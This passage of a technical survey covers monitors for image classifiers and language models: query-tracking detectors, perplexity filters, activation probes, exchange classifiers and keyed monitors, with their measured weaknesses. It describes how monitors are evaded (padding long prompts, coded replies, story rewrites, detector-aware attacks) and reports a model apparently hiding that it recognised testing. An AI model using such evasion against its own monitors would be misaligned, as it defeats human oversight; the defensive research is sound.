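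Storage is cheap. At 16 bits per number, each query takes 512 bytes, so a user who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill about 5.5 GB. Chen, Carlini and Wagner priced that at \$0.14 a month.

Bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated an attacker who switched accounts after every ban. The attack took 328 queries. The detector caught six of them, and the model answered the rest.

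### Matching fingerprints across all accounts

Blacklight, the system that Li, Shan and colleagues designed, therefore compares each query with those from every account and rejects the ones that match. It processes an image in four steps:

1. The software adds a secret random offset to each pixel value and rounds the result to coarse steps of 50 levels, which hides most tiny changes.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such segments.
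3. It turns each segment into a hash, a number that is practically impossible to convert back into pixels, and keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It looks up these hashes in the store and flags the image if more than 25 of them match a single earlier fingerprint.

If an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one level, each value has about a 2% chance of landing in a different step. A segment of 20 values then has a $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, chance of staying the same, so about 33 of the 50 hashes should match.

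Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image classifiers, and it detected every attack before the attack succeeded. Blacklight raised its first alarm after an average of two to eight queries for seven of the attacks, and after 18 to 42 for the eighth, Boundary. It flagged at least 96.8% of the queries in those seven attacks. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts.

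The false alarm rate was below 0.1% on the standard test images. On photographs from Flickr, grouped by subject, it ranged from 0.03% for flies to 1.01% for snails. A service with 100,000 ordinary requests a day might therefore have about 30 to 1,000 false alarms daily. These rates exclude duplicates, which made up 4% of the toaster pictures. A service could give an exact duplicate the same answer as before, since an attacker learns nothing new from a repeated answer.

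In an earlier draft, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) say each hash in a fingerprint takes up to 32 bytes. With 50 hashes per fingerprint, a million fingerprints take up to 1.6 GB, about three times as much as Chen, Carlini and Wagner's encodings, but they are much faster to search. Blacklight can check a query against 100,000 stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grows as more are stored. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector would add a delay 240 times as long as a normal prediction if it kept a million CIFAR-10 images from all users in one store.

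### Choosing a threshold when some queries are video frames

Consecutive frames from a fixed camera share most of their background, so they can look like an attack. Suppose a service receives 90,000 unrelated photographs and 10,000 camera frames a day. The team finds that a new frame typically shares 60% of its segments with an earlier frame, while attack queries share 80% with earlier ones.

If a fraction $f$ of the segments match, the chance of more than $T$ matches among the 50 hashes is roughly

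$$\sum_{k=T+1}^{50} \binom{50}{k} f^k (1-f)^{50-k}$$

This approximates an upper limit that Li, Shan and colleagues derived, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 came close to it. The table assumes that each frame or attack query has one close match in the store and that the photographs have none.

| Alarm if more than | Camera frames flagged | False alarms a day | Attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
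| 25 hashes match | 90% | 9,020 | Nearly 100% |
| 35 hashes match | 5.4% | 540 | 94% |
| 40 hashes match | 0.08% | 8 | 44% |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. At a threshold of 40, the monitor misses more than half of the attack queries but has only a 0.3% chance of missing ten in a row. That is good enough if a single alarm leads someone to investigate, but it is poor protection if the service only rejects the flagged queries, because an attack that needs 1,000 answers would get them in about 1,800 queries. At a threshold of 35, the same attack would take about 16,500 queries.

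Separate thresholds would work better here. With a threshold of 40 for registered cameras and 25 for everyone else, the service would have about eight false alarms a day and still catch nearly all attack queries from ordinary accounts. However, someone who took over a camera's account would face the weaker check.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found the same conflict in real footage. With its default settings for ImageNet, Blacklight flagged all 100 attacks but also 96 of 100 sequences of camera stills. After they tuned it to avoid false alarms, it flagged none of the camera sequences and only 41 of the attacks.

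A monitor that relies on similarity alone can't entirely avoid a trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false alarm rate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). The limit falls as ordinary queries become more alike. Teams should therefore set the threshold using traffic that includes any video, burst photographs or repeated product shots the system normally receives.

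### Looking at the whole sequence

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that detector-aware attacks raised success rates against four such defences, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100%. In response, later designs examine how a whole series of queries develops instead of looking for one close match.

Li, Zhang and colleagues link each new query to the most similar earlier one, gradually building a network of related queries. The software adds up the similarities within each connected group and looks for unusually high totals. A small neural network then examines the shape of each suspicious group. Attacks tend to produce many variations around one image, then many around the next, whereas ordinary queries form small, irregular clusters.

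In their tests, this detector flagged an average of 96% of attack queries with a false alarm rate of 0.04%. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about five for Blacklight. Detector-aware attacks succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 78% against Blacklight. However, the neural network had trained on examples of all six attacks in the tests, so these figures may overstate how well it would handle a new attack.

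Li, Zhang and colleagues also got much worse results for Blacklight than its designers had, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 3% of queries from the Boundary attack and 5% from the SurFree attack, while the designers had reported 95% and 98%. The difference may arise because Li, Zhang and colleagues let these attacks succeed with any wrong class, while the designers required a chosen one. A team that plans to block attacks by rejecting queries should itself measure the share of queries flagged, using both kinds of attack.

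Lee, Fang and Chang add a check on the model's scores. Their software first collects similar queries, using a looser match than Blacklight's. Once it has 15, it tests whether the score for the class predicted on the first query is correlated from one query to the next. An attacker builds on each answer, so the score tends to drift during an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang expect the scores for camera frames to vary without such a pattern. On the same ImageNet sequences that had caused trouble for Blacklight, this detector flagged all 100 attacks and no camera footage. It used at most about 25 MB of memory.

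A camera that slowly approaches an object, or films a street at dusk, could also produce steadily drifting scores, so a team should test the detector on such footage. The evidence on detector-aware attacks is also limited. None got past the first stage of the new detector within 50,000 queries, but in the same experiment none got past Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a 78% success rate against Blacklight, so the attacks in Lee, Fang and Chang's experiment were probably weak.

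### Attacks that leave little or no trail

A monitor that tracks related queries can't detect an attack that someone prepares elsewhere. Attacks often transfer between models, so an attacker can develop the image on a similar model and send the service only the finished result. An attacker who has an installed copy of the product can test on that instead.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their monitor with a classifier trained on adversarial images made with several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the error rate under a strong transferred attack from 59% to 16%. It also raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%, which would be unacceptable for many services.

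Some attackers don't need to alter a particular image. If any misclassified image will do, they can send unrelated images until the classifier makes a mistake. With a classifier that is 92% accurate, this takes about 13 attempts on average.

A shared store like Blacklight's can catch attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, but it also compares queries from different customers, so two people who upload different crops of the same news photograph could trigger an alarm. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which applies query tracking to attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions, acknowledges that attackers might use several identities but argues that this makes the attack less efficient and requires more queries.

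The store can't keep growing, so its owner has to delete old entries. The Blacklight paper suggests doing this every day or two. It calculates that with daily resets, the fastest attack it tested on CIFAR-10 would take about three years if the attacker used each reset to avoid detection. Resetting less often would slow such an attacker further, but it would also mean keeping information about users for longer.

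That information can be sensitive even if the service never stores the images. Anyone with access to the encoder and the stored encodings could check whether a user had submitted a particular medical scan or something very similar. Blacklight's hashes reveal less, but someone with both the stored hashes and the secret random values could run the same check for a known image. Deleting the secret values at each reset would prevent this for old hashes left in backups.

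### Limiting the scores that users receive

A service can slow the search by returning less information. In tests by Li, Shan and colleagues, one attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 12,621 queries when it received scores and 67,126 when it received only labels. On ImageNet, withholding the scores reduced the attack's success rate within 100,000 queries from 99% to 20%. More queries also give a similarity monitor more chances to detect the attack.

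Withholding scores does not stop attacks that need only the predicted label. One such attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 with an average of 1,205 queries, far fewer than the other attack needed even with scores.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's monitor, however, requires the service to withhold the scores. They found that a detector-aware attack could succeed against the monitor when the service returned the full list of probabilities.

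A service whose customers need scores could alter them slightly instead. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Sizhe Chen and colleagues (2022) change the returned scores to mislead attacks that rely on them. On CIFAR-10, their classifier remained 80.6% accurate after an attack that used 2,500 queries per image and changed pixels by up to 8/255, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training. The method did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and it improved calibration. But it offers no comparable protection against attackers who use only the labels or who send an image prepared on another model.

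Whatever the service returns to users, its owner can still log the original logits for internal monitors.

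## Monitoring language models

A language model receives text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Services built on these models need monitors mainly to catch misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Developers train the models to refuse such requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around that training, can still produce a harmful reply.

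Text has no equivalent of a small change to every pixel. Deleting "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A guarantee that covers all edits up to a certain size is therefore much less useful for text than for images.

A language model's output is also open-ended. An image classifier's confidence refers to one class from a fixed list, and that class is either right or wrong. A language model's probabilities refer to the next token, so they measure how predictable the wording is but not whether the reply is harmful. Detecting harm requires a separate classifier, the monitor. Like an image classifier, the monitor can be confidently wrong, by giving a harmful exchange a harm score close to zero.

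### Perplexity filters

Perplexity filters, which researchers proposed in 2023, are input-space monitors for text. A language model computes the probability of each token $t_i$ given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 0.0001, as in a string of random characters. The filter was a response to automated attacks that append gibberish to a request, which is easy to recognise by its high perplexity.

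A short piece of gibberish may barely raise the perplexity of a long prompt. With 980 ordinary tokens and 20 random ones, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 11.5. A filter can still catch the gibberish by scoring short stretches separately, because the stretch containing it has a perplexity of 10,000. But scoring more stretches creates more chances for a false alarm. Serial numbers, unusual code and languages the model rarely saw in training can all have high perplexity too.

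Fluent attacks are a more basic problem for perplexity filters. The logarithm of the perplexity is the negative log-density of the text divided by its length, so the filter is a density monitor that measures only how typical the wording is. A clearly written request for malware has typical wording. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite malicious requests as stories, and some of these still produced harmful replies. Text written by a language model usually has low perplexity, so a perplexity filter would probably not have flagged these stories.

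### Activation probes and long prompts

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations a language model computes while it processes text. Unlike the density detectors for image models, it learns from labelled examples of harm. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest is the linear probe. With $h_j$ for the activations at token $j$ in one of the middle layers, and $w$ for a list of learned weights, it computes

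$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

and converts this into a probability of harm, $1/(1+e^{-(f+b)})$, where $b$ is a learned constant. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt.

Averaging over all tokens works badly when the harmful part is a small share of the prompt. Suppose $b$ is zero, each token of a harmful request contributes 5 and each ordinary token contributes −4. In a prompt with 80 harmful and 20 ordinary tokens, the average is 3.2 and the probability of harm is 96%. If the same 80 tokens are in a 100,000-token prompt, the average is −3.99 and the probability is 1.8%, almost the same as without the request. The same dilution hides a few attacks from a drift monitor, but here it happens within a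 single input.

The table shows how often several monitors missed attacks in Kramár and colleagues' tests. The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens of source code.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0% |
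| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-means probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average of token scores, but a million ordinary tokens can still outweigh 80 harmful ones. The MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, so padding can't dilute them, but it raised far more false alarms on long prompts, where one stray token among a million is enough to trigger one. The rolling-means probe is a compromise that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

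All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced an attention probe's misses on long attacks to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. None of the probes did well on the rewritten attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many as the probes did.

### When a confident probe skips the second check

Because a probe takes little compute and a language model is often more accurate, Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below $\tau_1$, and as an attack if the score is at or above $\tau_2$. It sends the prompt to the language model only if the score is between the two thresholds.

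The best setting sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though an appendix gives the figure as about 3%. This setting had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars were wide. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Like a review queue for low-confidence predictions, a cascade can't correct confident errors, because it runs the larger model only when the probe's score is uncertain. In the example above, the probe gave the long prompt a harm probability of 1.8%. If $\tau_1$ were 5%, the cascade would let that prompt through without running the larger model, even though Flash caught 94% of the long attacks when given them.

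A team can partly close this gap by also sending the larger model a random sample of the prompts that the probe confidently passed. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day and sends 8,000 to the larger model. The probe confidently passes the other 92,000, of which 100 are attacks. Suppose also that the larger model catches 80% of the attacks it receives and flags 0.3% of the harmless prompts. These are roughly Flash's rates on the rewritten attacks and on ordinary short prompts, respectively.

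| Share of passed prompts checked | Extra checks a day | Increase in the larger model's work | Chance of catching at least one of the 100 attacks | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 | 1% | 8% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 920 | 12% | 55% | 3 |
| 5% | 4,600 | 58% | 98% | 14 |
| 10% | 9,200 | 115% | Nearly 100% | 28 |

If the cascade sent only 3% of prompts to the larger model, a 1% check would increase that model's work by about a third instead of an eighth. Either way, the total computation stays far below what the larger model would need to process every prompt.

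A 1% check catches fewer than one of the 100 attacks on an average day, so it does not protect the service directly. But it can reveal a blind spot within days, and the prompts it catches can become training examples for the probe. If the two monitors tend to miss the same attacks, these figures overstate how well the check works.

Kramár and colleagues caution against randomised cascades for security, because an attacker can repeat a request until it gets through by chance. This concern applies when chance determines whether the larger model reads a prompt that would otherwise be blocked. But a random check added to fixed thresholds can only increase scrutiny. If the check runs after the reply and the user doesn't see the result, repeating a request only makes a check more likely.

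None of this makes the system secure against an attacker who adapts to it. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite work arguing that reducing it is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. Google has nevertheless deployed probes in Gemini based on this research. A monitor that takes little compute and catches most unsophisticated misuse is still worth having, as long as nobody relies on it to stop a determined attacker.

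### Judging a reply together with its conversation

A prompt and its reply can each look harmless alone but be dangerous together. Anthropic ran into this problem with Constitutional Classifiers, its monitors for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Testers got past the reply classifier by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had also read the prompt.

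*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the conversation as the reply grows, so the service can stop a reply partway through. This is a kind of consistency check because it looks for unusual combinations of input and output. However, it tests whether the combination is harmful, not whether the reply correctly answers the prompt.

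The worked example showed that such a check needs evidence the attacker has not managed to change. With a language model, the attacker writes the prompt and influences the wording of the reply, but the reply still has to convey the information the attacker wants. Disguising that information can make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49% and 32% under two attacks that disguised the questions and answers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that other attacks may reduce a model's abilities less.

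Reading every exchange with a language model is expensive, so the final system starts with a linear probe. It reads activations from every layer of the protected model and smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one stray token doesn't raise an alarm. When the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, a separate exchange classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two logits:

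$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −6, the combined logit is −1.6, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. This makes the probe a more useful addition to the classifier than a second classifier would be.

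The system ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of requests to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests. The probe alone judged the other 94.5% or so, so here too, a harmful request that the probe confidently rates as harmless never reaches the classifier.

Paid testers also tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. The table shows the number of high-risk attacks, meaning those that drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer.

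| System | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Computing cost compared with the first system | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

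These counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. This is better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps, though the comparison is imperfect because the systems protected different models and the testers' rewards changed.

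Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Specialists outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A team that reads "no universal jailbreak found" in a vendor's report should ask who tested the system and for how long.

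### Probes for agents and unfamiliar attacks

Language models increasingly work as agents that run commands and read the results over long sessions. A single label for a whole session doesn't show where the harm occurs. When a model refuses a malicious request, for example, the refusal needs no intervention.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) labelled individual requests, actions and explanations. They used more than a million of these to train a probe for Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries memory from one token to the next, so each score can reflect earlier messages.

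With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe found 93.1% of the harmful pieces in the test set. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same sessions as text, found 72.7%. Some of this gap may come from the labels. An automated judge labeled both the training and test data, so the probe could have learned that judge's labeling patterns, while Kimi K3 received only written instructions.

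The probe's advantage over Kimi K3 was smaller or disappeared on data from other sources. On a public set of single requests, at the same setting, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although the probe scored every token and Kimi K3 judged whole sessions.

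Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against Beam. This was a zero-knowledge test, because the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. The estimated share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Even so, 16 of the 88 harmful goals had at least one successful attack that raised no alarm.

Probes often fail on new types of attack. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier work in which probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but had learned trigger words and failed to generalise. Such a probe relies on features that happen to accompany harm in its training data, so an attacker can evade it by leaving those features out.

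David and Fomin tested a simple way to improve probes. After the user's message, the software adds a short instruction to classify the input, reads the activations at the end of that instruction, and removes the instruction before the model replies. They tested each probe on attacks from a dataset it had not been trained on. An instruction to choose between "malicious" and "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on a Llama model and 3.2 on a Gemma model, but by only 0.6 on a Qwen model, where the probe already had little room to improve.

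An instruction to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well on all three. Asking the model to classify seems to make different kinds of attack easier to separate in its activations. Naming the real classes worked better at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is closer to how a service would run the probe. The method needs few enough resources to be worth trying, but a team should choose the wording by testing it on its own model.

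Running a probe on live traffic also takes some engineering. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues found that a probe reduced output speed by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model and by 0.6% when it had its own. The open-source library *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) can run a probe either before each new token or alongside the model without delaying it. Only the first arrangement can stop a reply before the next token. If the probe takes too long, the library can either block the request or let it continue unchecked. A team that lets requests continue should count the unchecked ones, because otherwise an overloaded monitor looks the same as one that has found nothing.

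### Monitors with a secret key

Many services use guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The most widely used ones are free to download, so an attacker can study an exact copy without querying the service.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, propose a monitor that depends on a secret. The service picks a random direction $w$ in the space of activations, which serves as the key. It then trains the language model a little further, so that the activations point towards $w$ when a reply breaks the rules and away from it otherwise. A second part of the training objective keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before. To check a reply, the software computes the cosine similarity between the activations $h$ and the key at each token:

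$$c = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}$$

The monitor adds up the similarities from several layers and averages them over the reply, giving later tokens more weight because harmful content tends to become more explicit as a reply goes on. It raises an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

An attacker is very unlikely to guess the key because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them is typically about 0.016. The same property lets a service assign a separate direction to each of its rules. In a test with 20 directions, the monitor identified the right one 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

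The table gives the share of harmful replies that each monitor missed at a false alarm rate of 1%. None of these attacks was designed to evade the monitor. LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard are public guard models. The ordinary probe used the same training data and layers as the keyed monitor.

| Attack family | LlamaGuard | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Keyed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
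| DeepInception | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Multilingual | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |

The keyed monitor was best on three of the four families, but it still missed between a third and two-thirds of the harmful replies. Its advantage was larger against detector-aware attacks, which evaded every other monitor at least 79% of the time. The key cut that evasion rate by more than half.

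The design assumes that users never learn whether a reply raised an alarm. A service that refuses flagged requests reveals each alarm, so the method suits silent logging and later investigation better than blocking. The service also has to be able to retrain the model, which most companies that rent one from another provider can't do.

### Flagging unusual internal reasons

Probes, guard models and keyed monitors need examples of the harm they should detect. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without such examples. A team collects cases in which it trusts the model's output, records what normally happens inside the model in those cases, and flags new outputs that the model produced through unusual internal processes.

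A language model that reviews expense claims might normally approve one because the receipt matches the amount. If it approves another because of a phrase hidden in the receipt, the output is still "approved", so a monitor that checks only outputs would find nothing unusual. But the computation behind the output may be different. Monitors that look for such differences usually use activations as a proxy for the model's reasons, so they are closely related to the activation detectors for image models.

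EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained language models to answer correctly in one context and make systematic errors in another. It then tested whether detectors trained only on the first context would flag answers from the second. The detectors did well on some tasks and poorly on others.

Monitoring language models involves two difficulties that also arise with image models. Unusual activations don't necessarily indicate harm, since a new topic or a new group of users can also produce them. Harmful inputs can also have ordinary activations. Aremu and colleagues cite work in which attackers found harmful prompts that monitors of a language model's activations classified as harmless.

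### Translating activations into text

An alarm about unusual activations is hard to investigate because an activation is just thousands of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into sentences. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction close to the original. The method is an autoencoder like those that detect unusual images, but its compressed form is text a person can read.

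Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so in its output, so a monitor that reads only the text could not have detected them. Other methods supported these findings.

The descriptions can still be wrong. Training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. A monitor built on them also needs a person or another model to judge whether a description is worrying, and that judge can be confidently wrong.

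The text that language models write may now reveal less about how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

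## Evaluating a monitor and setting its alarm threshold

Almost every monitor described so far did well in at least one test and badly in another. Before relying on a monitor, a team needs to test it on the kinds of attack they expect and set its threshold so that it raises no more alarms than they can handle.

### Fixing the attacker in advance

A test plan should state what the attacker knows, which distance metric applies to the perturbation, how large the perturbation may be and how many attempts the attacker gets. A tester who doesn't fix these in advance can keep adjusting the attack until the monitor looks good.

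The test should cover a range of perturbation sizes up to the limit. Larger perturbations made attacks harder for a low-confidence alarm to catch but easier for USAD, the batch test, so a result at a single size can overstate or understate how well a monitor detects attacks.

Carlini and Wagner use the three levels of knowledge as a sequence of tests:

1. Attack the classifier alone. If the detector misses these zero-knowledge attacks, the evaluation can stop.
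2. If the detector catches them, attack the classifier and detector together with full knowledge of both. If this fails, an attacker who knows less will fail too.
3. Only if the detector passes the first test and fails the second is it worth testing an attacker with limited knowledge. This test measures how much protection the owner gains by keeping the detector's parameters secret.

### Standard attacks, then detector-aware ones

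Using a weak attack in the first test of a detector makes it look much better than it is. For example, a detector attached to the first block of layers in a CIFAR-10 classifier looked almost perfect until Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack. They accept the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as a first check but not the only one, because its inventors designed it to show that networks behave almost linearly, not to produce the best attacks.

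Testers also need to use the same attack settings for every detector they compare. Lorenz and colleagues propose a series of test levels for out-of-distribution detectors, from standard attacks on a shared dataset to detector-aware attacks. They recommend the first level for every such detector, but do not consider resistance to detector-aware attacks the ultimate goal. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, but a team that uses one as a security control still needs to test it against detector-aware attacks.

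Testing a defence with standard attacks, even good ones, can overestimate its strength. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attack, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It mainly measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. For some models, it also lists a lower figure from an attack adapted to the model's design. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, one model's robust accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an adapted attack, and it lost first place. Another model's fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third's from 18.50% to 7.40%.

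A failed detector-aware attack may only mean that the tester built a poor attack, as with Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against the dropout detector. A tester can check an attack by removing the limit on the perturbation. An attacker with no limit could replace the picture with an ordinary photograph of another class, which should raise no alarm, so an attack that still fails is faulty.

*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, can do some of this checking by looking for defences that merely deprive attacks of useful gradients. It recognised 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases, its true success rate could be as low as 64%.

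It also helps if someone other than the designers runs the test. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the designers had not released the code, even on request. A buyer can make access to a vendor's detector for testing a condition of purchase.

### Datasets, distances and false alarms

Carlini and Wagner advised testing detectors on more than MNIST because those evaluated only on MNIST were typically useless on CIFAR-10, weaker there than other detectors, or incompatible with an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier. For a deployed system, the most relevant dataset is a sample of its own traffic.

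Testing a monitor with several distance measures is as important as testing it on several datasets. *Auto-ART* used several distance measures to test ten CIFAR-10 models designed to resist limited pixel changes, and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. The verifier trained on attacks showed a similar weakness when attacks were limited by $L_2$ distance instead of by the change to each pixel.

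Reporting only a detector's overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose half of the test inputs are attacks and a detector classifies 60% of all inputs correctly. It might catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, which would be useful, or it might catch every attack but flag 80% of clean inputs, too many for practical use. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask testers to report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate and, at a minimum, to give the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

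A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many attacks when its false alarm rate is set low. Suppose the scores of clean inputs and attacks both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 95%, which Hendrycks and Gimpel would rate as excellent. This detector catches 50% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only 8% at a rate of 0.01%.

Measuring such low false alarm rates takes a lot of clean data. If none of $n$ clean inputs raises an alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 can therefore show, at best, that the rate is below about 0.03%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean inputs with no alarms.

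### Tramèr's theorem

A claim about a detector is hard to judge without a standard of comparison. Tramèr converts it into a claim about a classifier, which can be compared with the best results on record.

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system, which either returns a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either returns the correct label or rejects it. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

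From this system one can build a classifier that never rejects. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and return that input's label.

This classifier is correct for every perturbation of size up to $\epsilon/2$. Suppose $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of the clean input $x$. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is in range and the system accepts it. Whatever input $x'$ the search finds, its distance from $x$ is at most

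$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Within that distance, the system never accepts an input with a wrong label, so the label of $x'$ is correct.

The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled input within $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attack at distance $\epsilon$ from $x$ gets a wrong label. The point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so it gets the correct label. It is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the attack, so the detector rejects the attack.

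This detector lowers accuracy on clean inputs. It accepts a clean input only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within $\epsilon/2$ of it, so its clean accuracy is no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Using the theorem as a plausibility test

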